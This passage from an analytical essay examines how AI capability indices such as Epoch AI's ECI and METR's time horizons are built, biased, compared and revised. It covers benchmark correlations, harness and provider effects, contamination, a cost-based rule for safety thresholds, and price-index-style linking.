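Paquin and Jain also tested choosing the 50 models with the best overall scores for STEM work. Eleven of those models, or 22%, were not in the top 50 for STEM. They concede that much of this comes from the smaller number of STEM questions, which makes the STEM ranking noisier. A random set of questions the same size as the STEM set displaced 14.4% of the models, and random groups of whole subjects displaced 22.4%. The displacement matters to someone choosing a model, but it is not evidence that STEM is a separate ability.

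The overall score was most misleading for models whose two abilities differed most. For more than four-fifths of models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. But Qwen2-72B, which Paquin and Jain describe as tuned for reasoning, was 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM. Someone looking for a specialist would therefore lose more by relying on the overall score than someone choosing among typical models.

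### The reply from correlations

Defenders of a single scale can point out that most benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared benchmarks using rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

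Other datasets give similar results. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores among leading models, and that no second component was distinguishable from random data. Rescaling the scores increased that share, unlike in Kearns's data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model were enough to describe the main pattern.

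*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in data from Artificial Analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. Strong correlations between existing tests can't show how models would do on abilities that nobody has built a test for.

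Correlations also depend on which models are in the data. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose models span a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024.

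A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose general capability rises by 15 points a year, and models released at the same time are equal in general capability. On each benchmark, a model also has a strength or weakness specific to that test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If releases are spread evenly over T years, the correlation between two benchmarks is:

(15T)² / 12 ÷ [(15T)² / 12 + 5²]

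The correlation is 0.43 for models released within one year and 0.95 for models released over five years, although the models' specific strengths and weaknesses are just as large in both cases. The higher figure applies when comparing models from 2021 and 2026, for which nearly any benchmark would work. The lower figure applies when choosing among this year's models.

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives METR's time horizons and FrontierMath as examples of highly correlated measures on which current models still differ. The correlation estimated for a single pair of benchmarks can also be very noisy, because some pairs may have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of at least 0.9 about one time in 24.

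However, showing that models have several distinct abilities would not by itself make separate scores more accurate. Suppose models' ability in mathematics typically differs from their general capability by 2 points, and a mathematics test has noise of 4 points. The test's mean squared error as a measure of mathematical ability is 4² = 16. If general capability is known precisely, using it instead has a mean squared error of 2² = 4, so the general score is the better guide to mathematics. The best combination gives the test a weight of 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2 and has a mean squared error of 3.2.

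If models' mathematical ability differed from their general capability by 8 points instead, the general score's squared error would be 64 and the test would be better. So separate estimates are most useful for specialised models and for abilities that tests can measure precisely. When models are similar or the tests are small, a general score may be more accurate even for a narrow question.

### Order without distance

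Another objection is that, even if models have only one ability, benchmark scores may show which of two models is more capable without showing by how much. Epoch AI, however, describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

Suppose three models released a year apart have ECIs of 120, 135 and 150. If the first model's time horizon is one hour, the launch-time rate of one doubling per 5 points puts the others at 8 and 64 hours. Both scales rank the models in the same order. The two gains are equal on the ECI, but in hours the second gain (56) is eight times the first (7).

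The scores alone can't determine which capability scale is right. Suppose a model has capability C and an expected benchmark score of s(C). For any strictly increasing function f, we can replace C with f(C) and the benchmark's curve s with s∘f⁻¹. The expected score is then s(f⁻¹(f(C))) = s(C), so every prediction stays the same even though the distances between models can change.

The ECI gets its distances from its logistic curve. Critics see no reason why puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks should all share that curve. They add that even a scale that perfectly measured performance on mathematics questions would not necessarily measure mathematical ability.

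An analyst could test whether this matters in practice by refitting the ECI with other common curves, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than it, and checking whether the apparent acceleration in 2024 still appears. The reply to this suggestion was that the acceleration would probably still appear with a different curve, but that this would not confirm it, because the data may not be enough to separate changes in the models from changes in the tests. If the acceleration disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence against it than its persistence would be for it.

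That reply leaves the critics in a position that is hard to refute, but they concede that an uneven scale still measures large changes roughly correctly. Reasonable changes to the curve would likely preserve the broad rise in the ECI, as Ho and colleagues' straight-line version suggests. The objection is more serious for claims that one release was a bigger advance than another, or that progress has recently changed speed.

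Some people therefore prefer measures with a more natural unit, such as time horizons, the money an agent earns, or how much faster people work with AI. An hour means the same thing outside the benchmark, and two hours is twice as long as one. A manager deciding how long a task to give an AI can use an estimate in hours, at least for tasks like METR's.

Hours are a good unit for the manager's question, but a doubtful one for measuring how much more capable AI has become. METR's time horizon estimates rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one increase would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. The time people need also rises steeply as tasks get harder for them, which may explain part of the exponential growth in time horizons.

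### Choosing an estimator for ranking, level or change

To **rank** models, an analyst needs only the right order. A bias that affects all the models equally doesn't change the order, so low noise matters most. Suppose one model is truly 5 points better than another, and errors are independent and normally distributed. In the running example, estimator A puts the two models in the right order about 96% of the time, and the noisier estimator B only about 72%. A's lower noise helps only if its tasks match the intended use, since a precise ranking of chemistry ability is little help to someone choosing a model for programming.

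Bias also matters when estimating the **level** of capability. B is better than A here, but if both measure the same ability, averaging them with equal weights is better still. The case for keeping them separate is strong only when they measure different things, such as performance on METR's self-contained tasks and performance on research work inside an AI company.

Measuring **change** requires the same estimator at both dates, which favours A. It also requires a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful for the question. A company that wants to know whether AI can take on longer jobs could use time horizons. Someone who wants to know whether progress has accelerated should check whether the answer holds on more than one scale.

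When analysts choose an estimate by the question, they are again free to pick a convenient one, unless they name the question and the estimator in advance. Publishing the other estimates too lets readers see whether the choice affected the conclusion.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold

A developer may plan to add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. If the danger comes from one ability, a general index is a poor guide to when safeguards are needed, because a specialised model could cross the threshold while its overall score was still modest. Even with an estimator for the right ability, the developer needs more than the most likely value to decide whether to add them.

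Let p be the probability that the model exceeds the threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the cost of a miss, which means leaving out safeguards that the model needed. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging gives the rule:

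act if p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%, even if the model is probably below the threshold.

This also means a noisier estimator should trigger safeguards at a lower reading. Suppose the threshold is 120 and the developer has no other information about the model. With an unbiased estimator like B, which has a standard deviation of 6, the probability that the model is above the threshold reaches 20% at a reading of about 115. If the standard deviation were 2, the probability would reach 20% at about 118.3.

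A point average leaves out the information that this rule needs. The table shows four ways of describing a model's capability when the threshold is 120:

| Evidence | Point estimate | Probability above 120 | Act at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate, standard deviation 10 | 110 | 16% | No |
| One estimate, standard deviation 15 | 110 | 25% | Yes |
| Estimates of 100 and 125, averaged as independent readings of one ability | 112.5 | 2% | No |
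| Estimates of 100 and 125, either of which may be the right one | 112.5 | 42% | Yes |

In the last two rows, each estimate has a standard deviation of 5. If both are treated as measurements of the same ability, their average has a standard deviation of about 3.5. But noise alone would seldom produce a gap of 25 points.

If the developer thinks either estimate could be right for this danger, it is better to mix them, as described for forecast dates. The lower estimate gives almost no chance of exceeding 120 and the higher one gives 84%, so an equal mixture gives 42%. The developer should act if the higher estimate has at least a 24% chance of being right.

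The cut-off also depends on the action. Running further tests after a false alarm does little harm. It might be reasonable to put that harm at one-nineteenth of the harm from a miss, which would justify testing at a probability of 5%. Withholding a model after a false alarm does much more harm. If it did as much harm as a miss, the cut-off would be 50%. Developers can apply the rule to each action separately if they have a probability, as in the later discussion of Anthropic's figures, but not if they have only an average.

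## Whether the biases stay constant and are independent

Following one estimator gives the right trend only if its bias is the same at both dates being compared, while averaging several removes bias only if they err in different directions.

In the example of A and B, A has so far been eight points too high at both dates. If its bias instead grows by d points between them, A's mean squared error for the change rises from 8 to d² + 8. The average of A and B includes only half of that growth, so its error rises from 20 to d²/4 + 20. The two errors are equal when d is 4, so the average is better than A alone only if A's bias grows by more than 4 points.

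This assumes that B doesn't drift. If B's bias grows by the same amount in the same direction, the average keeps the whole drift. Its error becomes d² + 20, which is worse than A's however large the drift:

| Drift in A's bias (d) | A alone | Average, B steady | Average, B drifts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 21 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| 6 | 44 | 29 | 56 |
| 8 | 72 | 36 | 84 |

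A can therefore exaggerate a true gain of 10 by up to 40%, or 4 points, before averaging becomes worthwhile. But because drift accumulates over time and noise doesn't, the better choice depends on the length of the period. If A's bias grew by one point a year, A would be better over periods shorter than four years, and the average would be better over longer ones.

Nobody can observe d directly, but researchers can measure some causes of bias one at a time and test whether they affect old and new models alike.

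### Harnesses and API providers

Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and that of Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. It adds that the harness matters most for weaker models. If a poor harness lowers weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores, an evaluator who never replaces it will overestimate progress. For example, if it lowered an older model's score by 15 points and a newer model's by 11, the gain between them would look four points too large.

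The effect can also be largest for the strongest model. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% under the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% under one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models.

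If ARC-AGI-3 had a logistic curve as steep as the one Epoch AI fits to the original ARC-AGI, those two scores would be about 30 ECI points apart, or roughly two years of progress. This conversion is crude because ARC-AGI-3 would have its own slope and 99.9% is at the ceiling. Still, someone who compared one model's standard score with another's tailored score could mistake a change of software for a new generation of AI.

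Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding the best that models can do. This follows the distinction between measuring change and measuring level. But a standard harness's bias stays constant only while new models need the same things from it as old ones. If models come to rely on memory features that the harness lacks, its scores will understate their progress.

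API providers, which run a model on their servers and sell access to it, can change scores even more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others in an Epoch AI test using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Changing the prompt and the randomness setting for another open model, gpt-oss, moved its average only between 74% and 80%, a difference Epoch AI could not distinguish from chance.

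Some providers rejected requests, returned empty answers or cut answers short. Epoch AI counted these failures as wrong answers in its experiment but normally removes them before publishing a score, so the worst figures are what a careless evaluator might report.

Provider faults mostly lower scores, and they affect new models more. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, and that the bugs that accompany new releases tend to disappear over time. An evaluator who tests every open model on its release day might have a fairly steady bias, but comparing a release-day score with an older model's score from a mature server will understate progress.

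### Scores that developers report

Developers have a reason to report favourable scores. To see whether they do, Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for Llama 4 Maverick, with a reported score of 69.8% and a measured score of 67%. For GPT-5, the scores were 85.7% and 84.5%.

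Each comparison could detect only a large discrepancy, because Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points. Pooling the eight comparisons, which Epoch AI didn't do, gives a more sensitive test. Reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's in six of the eight, and the average difference across all eight was about 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 if the errors are independent. An average exaggeration of more than about 2.5 points is therefore unlikely.

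This is good evidence that developers weren't inflating this benchmark, but a multiple-choice test gives them few ways to do so. Agentic tests, in which a model works through a task with tools, give them many more. When OpenAI tested o3 on SWE-bench Verified, technical problems limited it to 477 of the 500 tasks. If o3 would have failed all 23 missing tasks, leaving them out would have raised a true score of about 67% to 70%. The choice of harness can change a score by several times that amount. Any upward bias in developers' scores may therefore be growing as agentic tests replace multiple-choice ones, though Epoch AI's comparison can't show whether it is.

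A gap between a developer's score and an independent one also doesn't show which is wrong. MiniMax, another developer, reports that its model scores 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, which simulates customer service, with its own interface than with the standard one. An outsider using the standard interface would underestimate the model, even if MiniMax had reported its score honestly.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

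A benchmark can give wrong scores even when everyone runs it correctly. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. These are about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might score only about 84%.

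Faulty tests bias scores downwards, and the bias grows as models improve. They barely lower a weak model's score, because it would have failed most of those problems anyway. A strong model loses points it should have received, so the trend flattens near the top. FrontierMath has had this problem as well as SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI has had to issue a corrected version.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Contamination raises scores. It probably grows as well, because the longer a benchmark is public, the more copies of its answers end up in training data. So the two faults push the trend in opposite directions, and nothing guarantees that they cancel. A score well above 84% would itself be suspicious, since a model can pass an unreasonable test by remembering the accepted solution. (A later section looks at what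 happens to a trend without contaminated benchmarks.)

Some errors affect only one model. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench after reading existing solutions in the test environment, where someone had left each software project's full history, including later changes. Averaging over several benchmarks would reduce the effect of such an error.

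### The human times behind METR's horizons

Another source of bias in METR's time horizons is that they depend on how long people took to do the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while treating those human times as uncertain, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

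The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This supports METR's claim that its trend is more reliable than its levels. METR looks like estimator A in the example, with a large bias and little drift.

ErnestScribbler points out that drift could arise if METR had stronger programmers attempt the harder tasks, which can't be tested with METR's public data. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy tasks, and the horizons of the best models would be too low. True growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. Tom Cunningham worried that the times for long tasks were exaggerated, which would have the opposite effect.

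The difficulty that a minute of task length represents can also change. Lee lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise is between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI. METR's chart therefore overstates how much the difficulty of tasks AI could do rose in this period, relative to later progress.

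All these checks use METR's own tasks, so they can't show whether those tasks give a misleading picture of work in general.

### The preference for tasks that are easy to check

Nearly all benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a program or a grader can check quickly. METR acknowledges this in a list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes. Automatic scoring restricts the form of solutions, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for judgement. Few of the longer tasks require using a limited resource sparingly.

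This bias probably grows over time, because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and rewards it when it succeeds, so the developer needs a quick and reliable way to recognise success. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. If models improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, benchmarks made of such tasks will increasingly overstate how good the models are at other work.

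Averaging does not cancel the estimators' biases here, because they point in the same direction and grow together, as in the last column of the table.

METR has begun to test other kinds of work. The models that Kinniment and colleagues tested failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed the change but wants much more of this work.

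OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that ease of checking isn't the whole explanation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. Agents did better at communication even though it is harder to check automatically than code. Lenient grading may partly explain this, since TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

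### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Polls can be checked against election results, and the closest equivalent for AI capability estimates is a company's record of how often its agents succeed at real work. OpenAI began publishing such figures in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google published a similar chart for a single period.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to measure how far extrapolations of METR's chart overstate AI's ability in real research, and argues that the gap is growing. He calculates that AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

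Naam converts current models' ECI scores into time horizons at five points per doubling. The results are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which puts them at roughly six and nine hours. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, overestimated real task lengths by more than a factor of 100.

Some of this gap comes from the conversion. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own tests is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. This is 15 times OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's October agents used newer models. Naam also acknowledges that METR and the forecasters expected a difference, since an expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time METR assigns to a task. Allowing for that tenfold difference would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about 3.3-fold.

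How much the rest matters depends on whether the gap is constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap is constant, then at one doubling every four months, real work would lag about 20 months behind the converted figures but improve at the same rate, and a forecaster could correct for that by making every date about 20 months later. If the gap is growing, no fixed correction will work. Naam says it is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

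OpenAI gives figures for March as well. Success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. A rough calculation, which neither OpenAI nor Naam makes, turns these into time horizons. It treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and draws METR's type of curve through both points for each month:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
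|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time grew almost as fast as METR's trend of one doubling every four months, but the length at which they succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly, as Naam argues. The rates differ because October's curve is flatter than March's. Agents made large gains on long tasks, but the curve implies they became only slightly more reliable on short ones.

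Four success rates are too few for a precise estimate, and the 80% figures require extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those used in the calculation. The result also depends on letting the slope change. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, giving every model the same slope predicted results better than METR's method on 11 of 12 measures. If OpenAI's data had a single slope, equal to the average of March's and October's, both horizons would have doubled about every three and a half months and the gap wouldn't be widening.

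OpenAI published monthly figures for tasks of different lengths, which makes Naam's case stronger than this calculation alone would. The evidence that the gap is large is still much better than the evidence that it is growing.

Direct replies to Naam are scarce. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR and the ECI as evidence of rapid progress. METR's claims are compatible with much of what Naam says. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, quotes METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but only on "well-specified tasks". The rate of progress on such tasks could double while performance on work that calls for judgement improved more slowly.

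### Whether harder tasks could explain the gap

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, whereas a benchmark uses the same tasks for every model. The company warns that employees may have changed which tasks they assign as models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, according to the same report. With an elevenfold increase in use, the mix of tasks probably changed too.

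A small change in the mix of tasks could hide a lot of progress. Agents' success rate was 54 percentage points higher for monitoring training runs than for writing code to serve models. If researchers had moved a tenth of all tasks from monitoring to writing serving code, the overall success rate would have fallen by 5.4 percentage points without any change in the agents.

That is enough to account for the slower growth at 50% success in the table. If the March horizon of 51 minutes had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 171 minutes by October, and agents would have succeeded on about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. They succeeded on 46%, and moving about 7% of tasks from monitoring to serving code would explain the difference. At 80% success, the same pace would have given agents about an 88% chance on 16-minute tasks, so about 15% of tasks would have had to move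 to explain the slower growth.

The mix of tasks could also have become easier. Researchers learn which jobs agents do well and may send them more of those. If so, true progress was slower than OpenAI's figures suggest, and Naam's gap is widening faster than he thinks. OpenAI could check by keeping a sample of the March tasks and giving it to later agents. That would hold the mix constant, but it would also turn real work into a benchmark, which could leak or saturate like any other.

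No plausible change in the mix of work explains the size of the gap. If the ECI conversion applied to OpenAI's work, agents would succeed on 80% of tasks of about nine hours and on more than 80% of tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded on 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Even if all the work had been monitoring training runs, which agents did best, their overall success rate of 79% on that work would still be lower than the conversion predicts.

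### How independent the estimators are

The three estimators introduced at the beginning come from separate organisations, but they could still share data. The ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index use some different tests. The ECI includes WeirdML, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, which the Intelligence Index does not, and Artificial Analysis has its own tests, such as AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience.

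Even a large overlap in benchmarks would make their errors only moderately correlated. Suppose each index is a simple average and every benchmark has an independent error of the same size. If m benchmarks feed both the ECI's 41 and the Intelligence Index's nine, the correlation between the errors of the two indices is:

m / √(41 × 9)

The correlation is 0.16 with three shared benchmarks and would be 0.47 if all nine were shared. The actual indices weight their benchmarks unequally, so these figures are only a guide. Even two indices with no benchmark in common could have errors more closely correlated than that if both consisted of checkable tasks that developers train for.

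METR's time horizons are more separate from the ECI. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* shows figures taken directly from METR, but the ECI's curve works only with scores between 0 and 1, so a horizon in minutes can't be used without conversion. When Ho and colleagues compared their scale with METR's horizons, they were therefore checking it against an outside measure.

Converting ECI scores into time horizons removes that independence. The rule of five ECI points per doubling comes from models that METR had tested, so a time horizon calculated from an ECI score contains the errors of both estimators. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, converts Anthropic's AECI in this way and estimates that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate agrees with an extension of METR's trend, but the agreement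 is only weak evidence for that trend.

Agreement between versions of the same index is also weak evidence. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's own version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods differ, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong. But OpenAI borrowed Epoch AI's method, so a flaw in it could affect both figures.

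The same dependence can link organisations that seem to confirm one another. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. It drew on interviews, surveys and confidential data, but the main public evidence was that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then used METR's estimates when they revised their forecasts. A reader could count Anthropic, METR and the AI Futures Project as three sources for the acceleration, although an error in the AECI would affect all three.

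## How to change an estimator without breaking the series

An organisation that finds a fault in its estimator can keep publishing figures it knows to be wrong, or fix the fault and lose the direct comparison with its earlier figures. It faces the same choice when models saturate a benchmark, even if nobody has made a mistake. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back updates to keep its Intelligence Index stable through recent model launches, but in September it dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it.

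### Four remedies and their costs

An evaluator can keep using the old version unchanged for new models. Every score stays comparable, but known errors remain, and the tests become easier for newer models and more likely to leak.

Another option is to recompute the whole history with the new version. This takes little work if only the scoring or the statistics have changed, because the evaluator can reuse stored results. It takes much more work if the tasks have changed, and is sometimes impossible. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains, among other reasons, that developers had withdrawn some of the others and that models as old as GPT-2 would have needed a substantially different harness.

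A third remedy is linking, which joins the old and new versions through models scored on both. If those models score 13 points lower on the new version, the evaluator adds 13 points to every new score. Only a few models need to be scored on both versions, but linking assumes that the same conversion suits every model.

Finally, an evaluator can publish both versions. Readers can then see how much the revision matters, but someone has to pay for two sets of tests, and anyone who dislikes one figure can quote the other. The new version may also cover few models at first. Raschka's gallery of models lists Intelligence Index scores under both version 4.3.2 and version 5.0, but of the 87 models he could match to an Artificial Analysis page, only 15 had a version 5.0 total by early November.

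### How much error a link adds

In the running example, measuring a change with A at one date and B at the other gives a mean squared error of 104, mostly because A's bias of 8 doesn't cancel. If ten other models have readings from both estimators, the average gap between the readings estimates the difference in bias. Each gap has a variance of 2² + 6² = 40, so the average of ten has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

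Subtracting that average from A's reading removes the bias but adds the link's error. The mean squared error of the change falls from 104 to 4 + 36 + 4 = 44. Using A at both dates would still be better, with an error of 8, so an analyst shouldn't switch to a noisier estimator without a good reason.

A long series may need several links. If their errors are independent, three links with a standard deviation of 2 give a combined standard deviation of:

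√(2² + 2² + 2²) = √12 ≈ 3.5

If all three links err by 2 points in the same direction, the total error is 6.

### The precedent of price indices

Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, and the agency has to update the basket as shopping habits change. The agency usually links the old index to the new one using a period when it calculated both. If the old index is 120 in December and the new one starts at 100 that month, a rise in the new index to 103 puts the linked series at 120 × 1.03 = 123.6.

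Frequent linking can add a false trend to a series, which economists call chain drift. Suppose shoppers spend half their money on each of two goods. One goes on sale at half price, people stock up, and its share of spending rises to 80%. Then its price returns to normal. The first link uses the original shares and equals 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The second uses the shares from the sale and equals 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The linked index ends at 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35, a rise of 35%, although both prices are back where they started.

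AI indices can drift in a similar way when a benchmark leaks. Suppose leaked answers raise every recent model's score by 2 points, and the evaluator replaces the benchmark with a clean one. If it links the two versions through those recent models, the conversion adds the same 2 points to every later model's score. Three such replacements would add 6 points of false progress. Using a larger number of recent models wouldn't help, because they all share the error. The evaluator could instead link through models that predate the leak, if the new test isn't too hard to measure them.

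Agencies also distinguish between figures that people rely on and figures for research. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics normally treats its main consumer price index, before seasonal adjustment, as final once published, because benefits and contracts depend on it. It separately publishes a research series that applies current methods to past decades. An AI evaluator could likewise keep one set of figures that never changes and another that it recomputes whenever its methods improve.

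### METR's two revisions

METR's January revision shows why one conversion may not suit every model. These are the 50% time horizons, in minutes, before and after:

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
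| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the time horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so measured progress since 2023 became faster. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. But the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 1.1 doublings to 0.6, although both models' estimates rose.

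For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means about 26% more doublings a year (2.8 instead of 2.2). Some of the drop may come from the two trends using slightly different sets of models.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but explains that this is only mildly reassuring. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definition or human time of 53 of them, leaving 102 unchanged. An analyst could recalculate the time horizons on those 102 tasks alone to see how much of the revision comes from the rest. Educational testers often link versions of an exam through shared questions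 in this way.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it didn't use rigid criteria to choose them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts a small change in what the tasks measure.

To estimate the trend since 2019, METR combined the new figures with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. This doesn't establish that the revision hardly affected the long-run trend, because METR hadn't retested those three models, so their figures couldn't change. If retesting would have lowered them, as it lowered GPT-4's, growth since 2019 has been faster than the combined series shows.

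The second revision, in March, corrected a statistical mistake. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the curve-fitting software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve tends to cross 50% at a longer task length for a strong model, whose time horizon is near the long end of the suite, and at a shorter one for a weak model. The mistake therefore exaggerated the growth in time horizons.

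Suppose the correction lowered a recent model's time horizon by the full 20% and left an older model's unchanged. The growth between them would fall by log₂(1 / 0.8), or about 0.32 doublings. That would be 5% of the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4, but 13% of the 2.4 doublings from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5. The same correction generally raised 80% time horizons, so for strong models the two published measures moved in opposite directions.

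METR could recompute the results this time because it had the outcome of every run and only needed to refit the curves. But the figures from before and after the correction are both labeled Time Horizon 1.1, so anyone who quotes a time horizon should give the date as well as the version. METR lists the correction, dated 3 March, in its tracker's update log.

METR also tested changes that it did not adopt. Like Nguyen and Fithian, it found that a single slope for all models predicted unseen results better. Other reasonable curves would have lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%. METR corrected a clear mistake but kept its standard curve, which is sensible because if an evaluator adopted every small improvement, readers would struggle to tell whether estimates changed because of new models or new methods.

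### Artificial Analysis's new versions

Artificial Analysis revises its index far more often. Its version history lists nine versions from January to November 2026, four of which began in September.

Some changes were small enough that the existing scores could be recomputed. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one benchmark and three of the language models it uses as graders, then replaced all its published scores. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

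The move from version 4.1.1 to 4.3, a few weeks later, changed the tests themselves. Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents. It also replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0, and a customer-service benchmark with AutomationBench-AA. Five leading models have scores on both versions, according to figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) and its later posts give:

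| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
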